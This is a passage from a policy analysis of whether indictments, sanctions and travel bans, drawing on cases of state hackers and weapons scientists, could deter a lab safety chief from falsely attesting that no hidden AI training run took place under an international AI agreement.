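| Su Bin | Chinese aerospace businessman who guided military hackers to aircraft designs | Canada, June 2014 | Guilty plea in 2016, 46 months in prison |
| Peter Romar | Associate of the Syrian Electronic Army | Germany | Extradition and guilty plea in 2016 |
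| Karim Baratov | Hacker for hire who worked for Russian intelligence officers | Canada, March 2017 | Five years in prison |
| Yu Pingan | Chinese supplier of malware | Los Angeles, August 2017 | Guilty plea, release after about 18 months |
| Xu Yanjun | Chinese intelligence officer | Belgium, April 2018 | 20-year sentence, exchange in November 2024 |
| Xu Zewei | Chinese contractor | Italy, July 2025 | Extradition in April 2026, charges unproven |
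| Amir Barati | Iranian-Turkish hacker | Montenegro, June 2026 | Extradition by October 2026, charges unproven |

Xu Yanjun is the only serving officer among the eight. He worked for China's Ministry of State Security and tried to obtain trade secrets from Western aviation companies. The FBI arranged for an engineer he was cultivating to invite him to a meeting in Belgium, where police arrested him.

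*Deconstructing the U.S. Policy of Indicting Malicious State Cyber Actors* (Machtiger, 2022) uses a stricter test, counting only indictments in which prosecutors explicitly tied the hackers to a government. It found fifteen between 2014 and 2021. Eleven named at least one government employee, and the other four named only outsiders working for the state. Military hackers appeared more often than intelligence officers. Machtiger suggests that military hackers may be more numerous or more careless, or that prosecutors may avoid cases that would reveal how the United States spies on foreign intelligence services.

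Six of Machtiger's fifteen indictments came after Hinck and Maurer's list ended, and they added about 20 people. Prosecutors announced charges against seven more Chinese hackers in March 2024, against twelve Chinese contractors and police officers in March 2025, and against Xu Zewei and a co-defendant in July 2025. In August 2026 they added eight defendants to an older Iranian case, one of whom was already on Hinck and Maurer's list. These additions bring the total to about 140 people, not counting several other cases from the same years. If Xu Zewei and Barati are the only newer defendants arrested, between 5% and 6% of the total have been arrested.

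The hackers' record roughly supports the earlier example's assumption that a foreign state would catch 6% of exposed signers. The true lifetime risk may be higher, because two thirds of Hinck and Maurer's cases dated from 2017 or later and many defendants had had little time to make a mistake. But prosecutors sometimes publish charges because they have already made an arrest. Su Bin, Yu, Xu Zewei and Barati were in custody before the public learned of the charges against them. Including secret charges against people who are still free would lower the percentage, but nobody outside the government can count them.

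### Two arrests on holiday

The case against Xu Zewei describes in unusual detail how a state directs a contractor. Xu worked for Shanghai Powerock Network, one of many private companies that hack for the Chinese government, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Prosecutors allege that on 19 February 2020 he told an officer of the Shanghai State Security Bureau that he had broken into the network of a Texas university, and that three days later the officer told him to open specific mailboxes belonging to virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19.

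From late 2020 he allegedly took part in Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. Italian police arrested him in Milan while he was on holiday, and he now faces nine counts in Houston. He first appeared in an American court just over six years after the first alleged intrusion, about the same delay as in the earlier example.

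His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still at large. *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese 'Hafnium' hacker* (Greig, 2026) reported in October that the State Department was offering the money for information about Zhang's whereabouts. Prosecutors say the two men worked together under the same officers. Only one of them is in custody, perhaps mainly because he travelled to Italy.

Amir Barati was also on holiday, in the Montenegrin coastal town of Kotor, when police arrested him on 25 June 2026. Montenegro had extradited him to the United States by 1 October (Milic, 2026, *Iranian national extradited to US by Montenegro over alleged $3.4B cyberattack case*). Prosecutors accuse him of helping the Mabna Institute, a Tehran company, break into professors' email accounts between 2013 and 2017, partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

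Barati may have thought he was safe. Iran International noted that he was not among the nine people the FBI publicly named in 2018 over the same campaign. American prosecutors did not name him until August, two months after his arrest, when *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2026) listed him with those nine and seven others.

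*Iranian accused of hacking American universities extradited from Montenegro* (Greig, 2026) cites a report by Iran International that Iran's intelligence ministry arrested him in 2010 and coerced him into working for it for several years. He later left Iran, changed his name and became a Turkish citizen. If the report is right, leaving ended both the ministry's pressure on him and its protection. To use the coercion as a defence, he would have to show that it continued into the years covered by the charges and involved a serious enough threat.

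Both arrests depended on a third country's willingness to help, and even a small country can provide that help. Montenegrin police said that over three years their cooperation with the FBI had led to the arrest of seven people wanted by the United States, as Federalna's *Crna Gora izručila SAD-u muškarca osumnjičenog za hakerske napade* (2026) reported.

### Deterring the state

The first case against foreign military hackers provides the strongest evidence that indictments can change a government's behaviour. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with stealing commercial secrets from American companies including Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and Alcoa. None of the five has stood trial, but in September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal secrets for the benefit of its companies, and security firms reported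 a large drop in Chinese theft from American companies.

The indictment's share of that drop is disputed. The security company FireEye dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, soon after the charges and more than a year before the agreement. But other events could also have contributed. Canada arrested Su Bin in June 2014, and later reporting suggested that Chinese officials took his arrest more seriously than the indictment. Xi was also reorganising the army and tightening control over it, and in August 2015 the United States was openly preparing sanctions.

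The improvement didn't last. By late 2017 and early 2018, American researchers were reporting more theft, and some thought the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men linked to the ministry over a hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and the United States formally accused China of breaking the agreement. Hinck and Maurer concluded that the threat of further charges had clearly been too weak to enforce it.

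If the allegations against Xu Zewei are true, earlier cases also failed to stop the ministry's Shanghai branch from hacking American universities, though they may have encouraged it to use contractors. By February 2020, when officers in Shanghai were allegedly telling him which mailboxes to search, the United States had already charged several officers from the ministry's regional branches and was holding one of them, Xu Yanjun, in jail.

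Sceptics emphasise this pattern. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams called the strategy against Chinese hackers "a magnificent failure", as Machtiger noted, and Goldsmith later argued that charges without serious consequences had emboldened other governments. The security company CrowdStrike wrote in its 2019 threat report that several states had promised restraint in public while increasing their espionage. Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, described the 2014 charges as "speaking loudly and carrying a small stick".

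Some officials defend indictments without claiming that they deter governments. John Demers, who led the Justice Department's national security division, said the alternative to bringing charges was to watch in silence. Victims can also learn from charges who attacked them, and allies can get evidence they can use. Twelve allied governments joined the United States in condemning China in December 2018. These benefits come after the violation and are little help in predicting whether a government would start a hidden training run.

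The debate is hard to settle because researchers lack a proper comparison group, ideally hacking units similar to the indicted ones but whose members were never charged. Many operations have not led to charges. Machtiger cites a database of 155 suspected state operations against American targets between 2005 and 2020, compared with fifteen indictments, some of which covered several operations. But prosecutors don't pick cases at random. They brought no charges over the theft of millions of federal personnel records, discovered in 2015, apparently because the government saw it as traditional espionage. When Machtiger wrote, they also hadn't charged the Russian foreign intelligence officers behind the SolarWinds intrusions, perhaps because those officers were too good at hiding.

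Better concealment also makes the results hard to interpret. A unit that responds to an indictment by covering its tracks will look from the outside much like one that has stopped hacking. A hidden training run would pose the same problem, since charging one safety chief might lead the next government to tell fewer people.

### Deterring the individual

Even if charges don't change a government's behavior, they might discourage the people it needs. After Xu Zewei's extradition, Brett Leatherman of the FBI warned that other contractors "face the same risk". Contractors are the most plausible targets for such warnings because they can usually turn down work more easily than soldiers can. Maurer and Hinck (2019), in *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?*, thought that some might decide the work was no longer worth it. They said this was hard to judge because nobody had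 followed up in detail on many of the people still abroad.

The case of Ivan Yermakov, an officer in Russian military intelligence, suggests that charges alone can have little effect. American prosecutors charged him twice in 2018, first over the hacking of Democratic Party emails and then over attacks on anti-doping agencies. They later alleged that he took part from 2018 to 2020 in a private scheme to steal American companies' unpublished earnings reports and trade on them. If so, he continued for about two years after learning he was wanted.

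*Facing the Faceless Adversaries*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, examines who is likely to be deterred by "bare indictments", which are charges against people who will probably never face trial because their country has no extradition treaty with the United States. Using case studies from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, the dissertation argues that the main penalty is informal, because the charges label the hacker a criminal outcast. That tends to deter people who hack for status and, to a lesser extent, those who hack for excitement. It tends not to deter people who hack for money, which fits the allegation that Yermakov later hacked for profit.

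The argument is plausible, and it agrees with Nagin's view that other people's reactions can hurt more than the formal sentence. The dissertation acknowledges that nobody has rigorously proved that indictments alone deter. Motives are also hard to establish from case studies, particularly when researchers can't interview the people involved. A hacker who stops hacking after an indictment might have cared about status, or might have been reassigned because a publicly identified spy was no longer useful.

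A safety chief with colleagues abroad could lose a good deal of status from a foreign indictment. But fear of what the home state will do to someone who refuses matters more to the chief than status, excitement or money, and an indictment does nothing to reduce that fear.

### Confining the individual to safe countries

A public charge most dependably restricts the defendant's travel. The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, and a defendant who knows about the charges has to consider the risk of arrest in any of those countries for as long as the charges stand.

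However, an indictment restricts a suspect's travel only if the suspect knows about it. Xu Zewei and Barati would probably not have taken those holidays if they had expected to be arrested. Prosecutors usually have to choose between keeping charges secret, which gives them a better chance of making an arrest, and publishing them, which restricts travel immediately but warns the suspect to stay at home.

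In the earlier example, lost travel made up 96 of the 131 days in the expected foreign penalty. If the charges stayed secret and the chief went on travelling, those 96 days would disappear, and the chance of arrest would have to rise from 6% to about 23% to keep the expected penalty the same. Secrecy might achieve that for someone who travels often, but publication is probably better for someone who rarely leaves the country.

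Arrests also depend on having charges ready when suspects are within reach. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the headquarters of the OPCW. Their car contained equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The Dutch put them on a plane to Moscow. The men carried diplomatic passports, and the Dutch government described the operation as a military rather than a police matter. Hinck and Maurer think it likely that the United States had no sealed charges ready at the time. American prosecutors charged the four men that October, when they were already back in Russia.

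### Exchanges and retaliation

A conviction doesn't guarantee that the prisoner will serve the full sentence. A federal jury convicted Xu Yanjun in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years the following November. Two years later, after he had served about six years and eight months, a third of his sentence, the United States released him in an exchange that brought home three Americans held in China. Golestaneh received a pardon a month after pleading guilty, as part of an exchange with Iran that accompanied the nuclear deal. In August 2024 Russia got back Vladislav Klyushin, Yermakov's alleged partner in the trading scheme, less than a year after he received a nine-year sentence.

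Exchanges of this kind long predate hacking. In 1941, the United States sent a convicted Soviet agent home at the State Department's request. For a signer, the possibility of an exchange weakens the threat of prison but leaves most of the foreign penalty in place. If the chief in the example expected to serve only a third of a ten-year sentence, the prison part of that penalty would fall from 35 days to about 12, but the 96 days for lost travel would stay the same.

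The home state can also retaliate against the country that made the arrest, even if another country brought the charges. After Canada arrested Su Bin in 2014, China detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a coffee shop near the North Korean border. After Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese technology company Huawei, in December 2018, China detained two more Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. China released them in September 2021, on the day Meng made a deal with American prosecutors and left Canada.

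Meng's alleged offence was closer to a false attestation than any of the hacking was. Prosecutors accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran, and in the 2021 deal she accepted a statement of facts saying that she had. The United States later dropped the charges against her but kept pursuing the company. *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* (Frank, 2026) reports that a jury in Brooklyn convicted Huawei and three affiliates in November 2026 on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud. Huawei plans to appeal. The Chinese government went to great lengths to get Meng back, even though prosecutors did not claim that it had ordered her to mislead the bank. A government that had ordered a false attestation would have a stronger motive to recover the safety chief who signed it, because that person could describe the hidden run to foreign investigators.

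Governments can also respond to indictments with charges of their own. Hinck and Maurer wrote in 2020 that America's adversaries had not yet prosecuted American officials, although Russia had sanctioned Justice Department officials over the seizure of a Russian hacker in the Maldives. In April 2025, police in the Chinese city of Harbin put three alleged employees of the US National Security Agency on a wanted list, accusing them of attacking the Asian Winter Games' computer systems. Under an AI agreement, a state whose signer had been charged could respond by accusing an honest safety chief in the rival country.

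Retaliation may help explain why few countries besides the United States have brought such cases. Germany issued a warrant for a Russian officer over the hacking of its parliament, but Swedish prosecutors declined to charge Russian military hackers because the hackers had acted for their government. That objection is close to functional immunity. If other parties to an AI agreement were as reluctant, the threat of prosecution for a signer would come mostly from one rival and its closest allies.

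### How a signer differs from a hacker

Identifying a hacker can take years. Investigators must trace an intrusion to a group and then find out which person carried it out, and some of Hinck and Maurer's cases became public several years after the hacking. An attestation identifies its signer from the start. North Korea could call Park Jin Hyok, the programmer charged over the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a "non-entity". A government could hardly deny that its safety chief existed after sending that person's signature to a rival every quarter.

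It is easier to prove a case against hackers than against a lab chief who hides a run, because hackers leave traces on their victims' machines. Evidence of a hidden run would probably come from an informant or an intercepted message, which American prosecutors have often been unable to use without exposing the source. A rival government with an informant inside the lab might well choose to keep learning about the run rather than charge the chief.

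Being named in an indictment can damage a hacker's career even at home, because secrecy is part of a hacker's value to an intelligence service. But a safety chief's name is already public, and the home state might be glad to keep a chief who had proved willing to lie for it.

A chief also has less reason than Barati to assume that nobody is looking. Anyone who has signed a false form knows that the rival has their name and that charges could already exist in secret. A cautious chief might therefore stop travelling abroad before any indictment appears, which would lower the risk of arrest but bring the loss of travel forward. Someone who publishes with foreign researchers, attends conferences abroad or has children studying there would feel that loss more than most army hackers would. In the earlier example, the chief would refuse to sign only if each year without travel were at least about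 half as bad as a year in prison. Missing conferences is unlikely to be that bad, but rarely seeing a child throughout their twenties might be.

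## What sanctions and travel bans do to weapons scientists and officials

A foreign government can put the safety chief on a sanctions list without charging them with a crime. This step, called designation, usually freezes the person's assets and bars them from entering the country. For two decades governments have designated people in weapons programmes, who resemble the safety chief more closely than the hackers do. Many are scientists with university posts whose work for the state is partly secret.

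### How a designation works

The UN Security Council can list a person on behalf of every member state. The European Union, the United States and other governments keep their own lists. In the United States, the State Department and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) make the designations.

Sanctioning someone requires far less proof than convicting them of a crime. OFAC needs only a "reason to believe" that the person meets the criteria, and American courts rarely second-guess it, although National Law Review adds that OFAC usually gathers much more evidence in case it is sued. The Global Magnitsky Act, an American law on corruption and human rights abuses abroad, requires only "credible evidence", which is less than a claimant needs to win an ordinary civil case (Moiseienko, Musni and Van Der Merwe, 2023, *A Journey of 20*).

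A low standard of proof makes it easier to penalise a false attestation, because what the signer knew is the hardest thing to prove. A government with an informant inside the lab could also put the lab's chief on a sanctions list without showing the chief its intelligence, though the home state might still guess the source.

The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program* reproduces the announcements of one set of American designations, from March 2019. Americans, and anyone in the United States, had to freeze any property they held for the listed people, report it to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control and refuse further dealings with them. The ban also covered payments that only passed through the United States. Foreigners who gave a listed person material support, and foreign banks that knowingly handled a significant transaction for one, risked sanctions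 themselves. Most of the enforcement therefore falls to private companies, many of them outside the United States.

A listed person can ask OFAC for removal on two grounds, which OFAC's *Quick-Reference Guide* calls "insufficient basis", which includes mistaken identity, and "change in circumstances", such as resigning from the relevant job. OFAC opened an online portal for these petitions in June 2026 but kept the same legal test, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *From Designation to Delisting* (2026) explained. Someone whose petition fails can try again only with new arguments or evidence.

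The UN procedure is slower. Most listed people apply for removal to an official called the Focal Point, under rules that the Security Council adopted unanimously in July 2024 (United Nations, *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting*, 2024). The rules allow four months for gathering information, two for dialogue and two for a decision, with extensions (UN Security Council, 2024). The Focal Point summarises the case but may not recommend an outcome. If no committee member or state concerned supports removal during the two-month decision period, the request counts as rejected.

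### Iran's weapons scientists

The Security Council began listing people in Iran's nuclear and missile programmes in December 2006. In March 2007 it added Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist who had worked on the part of a nuclear weapon that starts the chain reaction. He received a national award for professors that year, and in 2011 the government made him head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. He later sat in parliament and ran for president. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* notes that he was still under Western sanctions when he said on Iranian television, shortly before his death in 2025, that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

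In March 2019 the United States sanctioned 14 people and 17 entities linked to SPND, an Iranian defence research organisation. SPND's founder, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, had allegedly run Iran's nuclear weapons programme before 2004. He had been under American sanctions since 2008, three years before he founded SPND, and SPND had been under them since 2014.

The new sanctions named people well below the leadership, including an explosives expert, a specialist in calculations, and a front company's commercial manager, who dealt with customs. *New U.S. Sanctions Put Spotlight on Iranian Research Institute* (Stone, 2019) reports that the names seemed to come from documents Israel had seized the year before, and that the sanctions aimed to limit the scientists' chances to do research abroad and attend international conferences.

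The State Department also told Iran's next generation of scientists that they had "two paths": they could do "noble work" elsewhere or join a weapons organisation and risk sanctions. But SPND had employed as many as 1,500 people, and the 14 people listed were less than 1% of them. A recruit could reasonably expect to stay off the list, at least until reaching a senior post.

On 12 May 2025 the United States sanctioned three more Iranians and one entity with ties to SPND. The US State Department's *U.S. Sanctions Related to Iranian Nuclear-Related Research with Potential Military Applications* (2025) says the aim was to "delay and degrade" SPND's research. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, head of SPND's Shahid Karimi Group, which works on explosives, was among those sanctioned that month. The United States had sanctioned the group and its then head in 2019, and six years later the group still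 existed and had a new head.

UN sanctions that had lapsed under the 2015 nuclear deal returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking its commitments. Russia and China reject the return as invalid, so a UN travel ban may not keep a listed Iranian out of either country. The United States has continued to impose its own sanctions during the war that began in February 2026. On 29 September it listed 13 people and entities, some of them in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan, for helping Iran obtain weapons and components. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) described the listings as part of an effort to isolate Iran economically and make it negotiate an end to the war. That aim has little to do with any one scientist's choice of career.

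### Whether the listings put off recruits

Outsiders have no reliable count of the scientists SPND lost or failed to hire because of sanctions. Most of the evidence is what Iranian scientists have told reporters.

The clearest sign of deterrence came long before the SPND listings. Hadi Hadizadeh, a nuclear physicist in Mashhad, said in Physics Today's *Sanctions on Iran slow science, slam a scientist* (2010) that PhD students in his field couldn't get visas to study abroad, and that he was encouraging people not to go into it. This suggests that losing access to foreign universities can steer young people away from a sensitive subject. But the visa refusals affected a whole field, including students with no connection to weapons. Those students were almost certain to be refused, whereas an SPND recruit faced a small chance of being listed some years later.

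Many other scientists, however, said that little had changed for them professionally after the United States restored its sanctions in 2018, and that the collapse of Iran's currency did more harm, as Physics Today's *Iranian scientists persevere under renewed sanctions* (2019) reported. Those interviews covered mostly civilian researchers and appeared two months before the SPND listings, so they are better evidence about sanctions on the country than about designation. In the same article, the physicist and former deputy minister Reza Mansouri estimated that 90% of physics students from Sharif University of Technology left Iran after their bachelor's degrees. A travel ban would be a serious threat to them, but SPND presumably recruits mostly from those who stay or come back.

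The effect of the listings has been almost impossible to isolate since June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security identified 19 people, most of them scientists or engineers, who died in that month's war between Israel and Iran. Israel's military named eleven of them as nuclear scientists it had killed. The United States had listed four of the eleven in March 2019 and a fifth, Seddighi Saber, only weeks before the war. Israel also warned a much larger group of scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. If fewer physicists join SPND now, fear of an airstrike is a more likely reason than fear of a visa refusal. The earlier years don't provide a clean test either, because six scientists had died in attacks before the war, mostly between 2010 and 2012 and in 2020.

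### A physicist who said his listing was a mistake

In June 2010 the Security Council added one person to its Iran sanctions list, Javad Rahighi, whom it described as head of a nuclear technology centre in Esfahan. Rahighi had worked there from 1986 to 1991, but colleagues said he had never run it and had nothing to do with enriching uranium. He learned of the listing from television. The European Union had already listed him in 2008 and turned down his appeal.

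"It is paralyzing my life," Rahighi told Physics Today. A UN spokesperson would say only that the listing was related to confidential information. Yousuf Makdisi, an American physicist who had helped with a letter to the EU supporting Rahighi, said that Rahighi didn't seem to be on any American list, but that nobody could verify that his hands were clean. Governments can easily list people when the evidence is secret, and even outsiders who want to help then have difficulty showing that a listing is a mistake.

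Rahighi's career in Iran survived, and by 2019 he was leading a project to build a national synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for research. But in November 2018 he was stopped in Copenhagen and detained for two days, apparently because of another mistake connected with sanctions.

Mistakes like these also weaken deterrence, because a physicist who could end up on the list anyway gains less by avoiding weapons work. Mistaken identity is unlikely with an attestation, since the signer's name is on the form. A more likely mistake is listing an honest safety chief whose colleagues hid the run.

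### What the wider studies measured

The largest study of designation and similar measures comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials. The consortium examined UN sanctions aimed at particular people, groups or goods instead of whole economies. Its final database covers 63 episodes in 23 country regimes between 1991 and 2014, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. For each episode, researchers judged whether the sanctions had coerced the targets into changing course, constrained what they could do, or effectively signaled that they had broken a norm.

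Biersteker and van Bergeijk reported in *How and when do sanctions work?* that sanctions succeeded at coercion only 10% of the time, and at constraining or signalling 27% of the time. The preliminary figures, from 56 episodes, had been 13% for coercing, 42% for constraining and 43% for signalling. Such large revisions suggest that the scores depend heavily on how researchers classify the cases. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) also warned that the UN had combined sanctions with other measures in all 56 episodes, which makes the effect of the sanctions hard to isolate. Lucas's literature review, *Imposing Sanctions on Individuals* (2022), nevertheless found a consensus that listing individuals does little to force major policy changes, though it can restrict their resources.

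*The Design and Impacts of Individual Sanctions* (Portela and Van Laer, 2022) draws on interviews with six Ivorians and five Zimbabweans whom the UN, the EU or the United States had listed. Several described serious disruption. One Ivorian politician called the travel ban "a big political handicap", and another man said his children had missed school because of the asset freeze. But none said that sanctions had changed their political views, and a former Zimbabwean minister said he would have felt unrecognised if he had been left off the list. Most had learned of their listing from newspapers, or didn't know about it until the interview.

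Portela and Van Laer acknowledge that the eleven people who agreed to talk can't represent everyone on the lists. People with little power, or with a grievance to air, may have been more willing to take part. Someone who had quietly changed sides under pressure might also be reluctant to admit it.

*Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2022) examined whether companies refuse to serve people under sanctions. The researchers sent more than 10,000 emails to 6,068 law firms, accountants and company-formation agents, asking for a shell company or a bank account. Some emails used the names of six Russian officials on Magnitsky sanctions lists, with only the middle initial changed. Others used innocuous names from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The first round ended more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion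 of Ukraine in February 2022, and the second took place in May 2022.

| Response | Ordinary names, 2019–20 | Listed names, 2019–20 | Ordinary names, 2022 | Listed names, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reply, countries with Magnitsky laws | 75.6% | 77.5% | 68.1% | 84.5% |
| Offer without proper identity checks, same countries | 4.1% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 3.3% |
| No reply, other countries | 62.8% | 64.0% | 63.0% | 77.4% |
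| Offer without proper identity checks, other countries | 7.2% | 9.6% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, firms treated the listed officials much like anyone else, even where the law required them to refuse. Afterwards they became much warier, although the sanctions laws hadn't changed. Firms in countries without those laws also became warier, but generally less so. According to UT Austin News' *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion*, a listed official needed an average of 14 emails to obtain an anonymous company in 2020 and about twice as many by mid-2022. Sending that many emails would still take only an afternoon.

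The experiment didn't include unlisted Russians. Some firms in 2022 may have been avoiding Russian customers in general, and if so, the results overstate how well they were screening for sanctions. Either way, public attention seems to have mattered more than the law. A safety chief exposed during an international crisis over a hidden training run might be turned away everywhere, but one exposed in a quiet year might not be.

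Moiseienko and colleagues followed the first 20 people the United States sanctioned for corruption under the Global Magnitsky Act. They treated three brothers as one case, which made 18 case studies, and in a third of these they found no visible effect apart from media scrutiny. They recommended choosing targets who rely on the international financial system. A safety chief on a local salary may have no foreign assets to freeze, so the travel ban would probably matter more.

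### Deterring people who are not yet on a list

All of these studies begin after someone has been listed, but the safety chief decides whether to sign before that happens. The relevant question is therefore whether the prospect of being listed deters people.

Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them, and report that a threat contributed to Yemeni President Saleh's decision to step down in 2012. People who give in to a threat are never listed, so studies of listed people mostly miss cases where deterrence worked. But Saleh could satisfy the governments threatening him by leaving office, whereas a chief who satisfies a foreign government by refusing to sign still has to face the security service at home.

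Another reason to print the penalty on the attestation form is that sanctions can't deter people who don't know they are at risk. Most of the listed people Portela and Van Laer interviewed had apparently received no warning.

Sanctions also do little to deter a chief who is already listed for signing one false form from signing another, unless there is a way off the list. OFAC says the ultimate goal of sanctions is to encourage changes in behaviour, and a chief who resigned might qualify for removal because their circumstances had changed. An AI agreement could require more than resignation, such as a full account of the hidden run.

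But making removal easier reduces the expected penalty. In the earlier example, 20 years without foreign travel accounted for 96 days of the expected foreign penalty. If the chief expected to get off the list after five years, that would fall to 45 days. Removal should therefore depend on helping to expose the run, not just on time passing.

### How a home state can make up the loss

A government can replace much of what a person loses to sanctions. After the United States sanctioned Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's chief executive, in 2020, she said the government was paying her salary in cash because she had no bank account, and that she had piles of it at home. Iran promoted Abbasi-Davani, and Turkey put the banker Atilla in charge of a stock exchange after he served a prison sentence in the United States. Biersteker and van Bergeijk note that authoritarian governments can shift the losses from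 sanctions onto their opponents and reward their supporters.

Wealthy people can also reduce the effect of sanctions on them. Russian oligarchs appear to have done so by rearranging their companies, according to research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

A listing may even help the person's career. Portela and Van Laer cite an earlier interview in which a former Liberian minister said his listing had confirmed his loyalty and removed any suspicion that he was close to hostile foreign powers. A safety chief with many foreign friends might welcome the same proof. The home state can't restore access to those friends, but it only has to offer something the chief values as much. In the example, a reward as valuable to the chief as avoiding 96 days in prison would make up for the lost travel, and a good promotion might be enough.

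The United States and China, the two countries most likely to make an AI agreement, also differ in how much their sanctions can hurt an individual. Banks around the world avoid people on American sanctions lists because the banks need access to dollars. A Chinese listing would keep an American safety chief out of China and freeze any assets there, but most banks elsewhere could ignore it. The threat would be more even if all the parties to the agreement jointly sanctioned anyone who signed a false attestation.

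### Listing false signers automatically

An agreement could require every party to add a signer to its sanctions list once the international agency found that the signer's attestation was false. This would remove the temptation to spare signers who come from an important trading partner. It would also give signers a much clearer warning than SPND recruits received, because every such finding would lead to a listing.

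The Security Council couldn't run such a system against American or Chinese signers, because both countries have a veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided a similar problem. Once a party complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's allies couldn't block them with a veto. An AI agreement could similarly put the signer on every party's list 30 days after the agency's finding, unless a large majority of the parties voted against the listing.

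Automatic listing wouldn't change the chief's decision in the example. The 96 days are already based on every exposed signer losing foreign travel, so the rule would make that assumption more realistic without adding to the penalty. Even if exposure were certain, the lost travel would be equivalent to about 320 days in prison, compared with 548 for refusing to sign. The threat of losing travel could deter a signer whose risk of detention for refusing was 25% instead of 50%, but only if inspections and intelligence made exposure close to certain.

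The rule would also need to distinguish lies from statements the signer didn't know were false. The agency might prove that a hidden run took place without knowing whether the chief was aware of it. One solution is to suspend the signer's foreign travel at once, but to make the listing permanent only if an independent panel finds that the chief probably knew. If the panel misses its deadline, the chief's name should come off the list automatically. This would reverse the UN's rule that an unanswered request fails, so delay would work against the governments that want to keep the person listed. Some liars would escape, but that is easier to accept than leaving an honest chief in Rahighi's position for years.

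Coerced signers need different treatment. A chief who secretly tells the agency about the run deserves to come off the list, but removing the name suddenly would show the security service who had talked. The agency could promise removal in a sealed decision and keep the name on the public list until the chief and the chief's family are safe.

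## Whether a later government would hold signers to account

The sceptic's third premise is that a state won't punish a violation it ordered. That may be true of the government that ordered it but not of a later one, which takes over the police, the courts and whatever is left of the archives.

Weapons scientists provide the closest comparison, because several governments with secret weapons programmes have since fallen.

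### Weapons staff after the fall

| Person | Work | What happened under the new authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Amir al-Saadi | Saddam Hussein's scientific adviser | American detention for more than a year, no trial |
| Rihab Taha | Leading scientist in Iraq's biological weapons programme | American detention from May 2003 to December 2005, no trial |
| Huda Ammash | Iraqi microbiologist and senior Ba'ath Party official | American detention from May 2003 to December 2005, no trial |
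| Mahdi Obeidi | Head of Iraq's uranium centrifuge programme | Brief arrest, then resettlement in the United States |
| Mohammad al-Izmerly | Iraqi chemist who worked on poisons | Death in American custody in early 2004 |
| Wouter Basson | Head of apartheid South Africa's chemical and biological programme | Army job in 1995, arrest in 1997, acquittal in 2002 |
| Waldo Stumpf | Head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation | Same job for years after 1994 |
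| Matouq Matouq | Head of Libya's nuclear programme | Reported capture in 2011, no known trial over weapons |
| Ahmad Habib Ali | Head of a Syrian sarin unit | Arrest in July 2026, no reported trial by early December |

None of the nine is known to have been convicted for weapons work, but several were detained and one, al-Izmerly, died. An Iraqi autopsy attributed his death to a blow to the head.

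Al-Saadi surrendered days after Baghdad fell, insisting that Iraq had no banned weapons left. American forces kept holding him after their own investigators had found no stockpiles. A suspicious new government could treat an honest safety chief the same way, which would weaken deterrence just as mistaken sanctions listings do. Obeidi did much better because he had centrifuge parts and drawings to trade. He had buried them in his garden in 1991, on the regime's orders, and he gave them to the CIA in 2003.

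The United States also paid some of his former colleagues. The State Department feared that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to other governments or to terrorists, so it set up a centre in Baghdad that gave them monthly stipends and civilian projects. It had no such fear about the people who had used the weapons. An Iraqi tribunal sentenced Ali Hassan al-Majid, known as "Chemical Ali", to death for crimes that included gassing Kurdish civilians, and the government hanged him in 2010. A Dutch court sentenced Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq the ingredients for mustard gas, to 15 years in prison for complicity in war crimes, and an appeal court lengthened the sentence. Although he was an outside supplier, he received a far heavier punishment than the scientists who ran the programme.

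Iraq is an awkward precedent because the first authority after Saddam was a foreign army that had invaded over these weapons. South Africa's new government, by contrast, was elected. It knew enough about Basson to be worried, and in 1995 it put him back on the military payroll, partly because Britain and the United States were alarmed by his trips to Libya. Police arrested him two years later in a drugs case, and prosecutors eventually charged him with dozens of offences, including murder, fraud and drug dealing. The judge dismissed the charges of conspiring to kill people outside South Africa, heard roughly 150 prosecution witnesses, and acquitted Basson of everything else in April 2002. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2005 that the conspiracy charges should have gone ahead, but prosecutors declined to bring them again.

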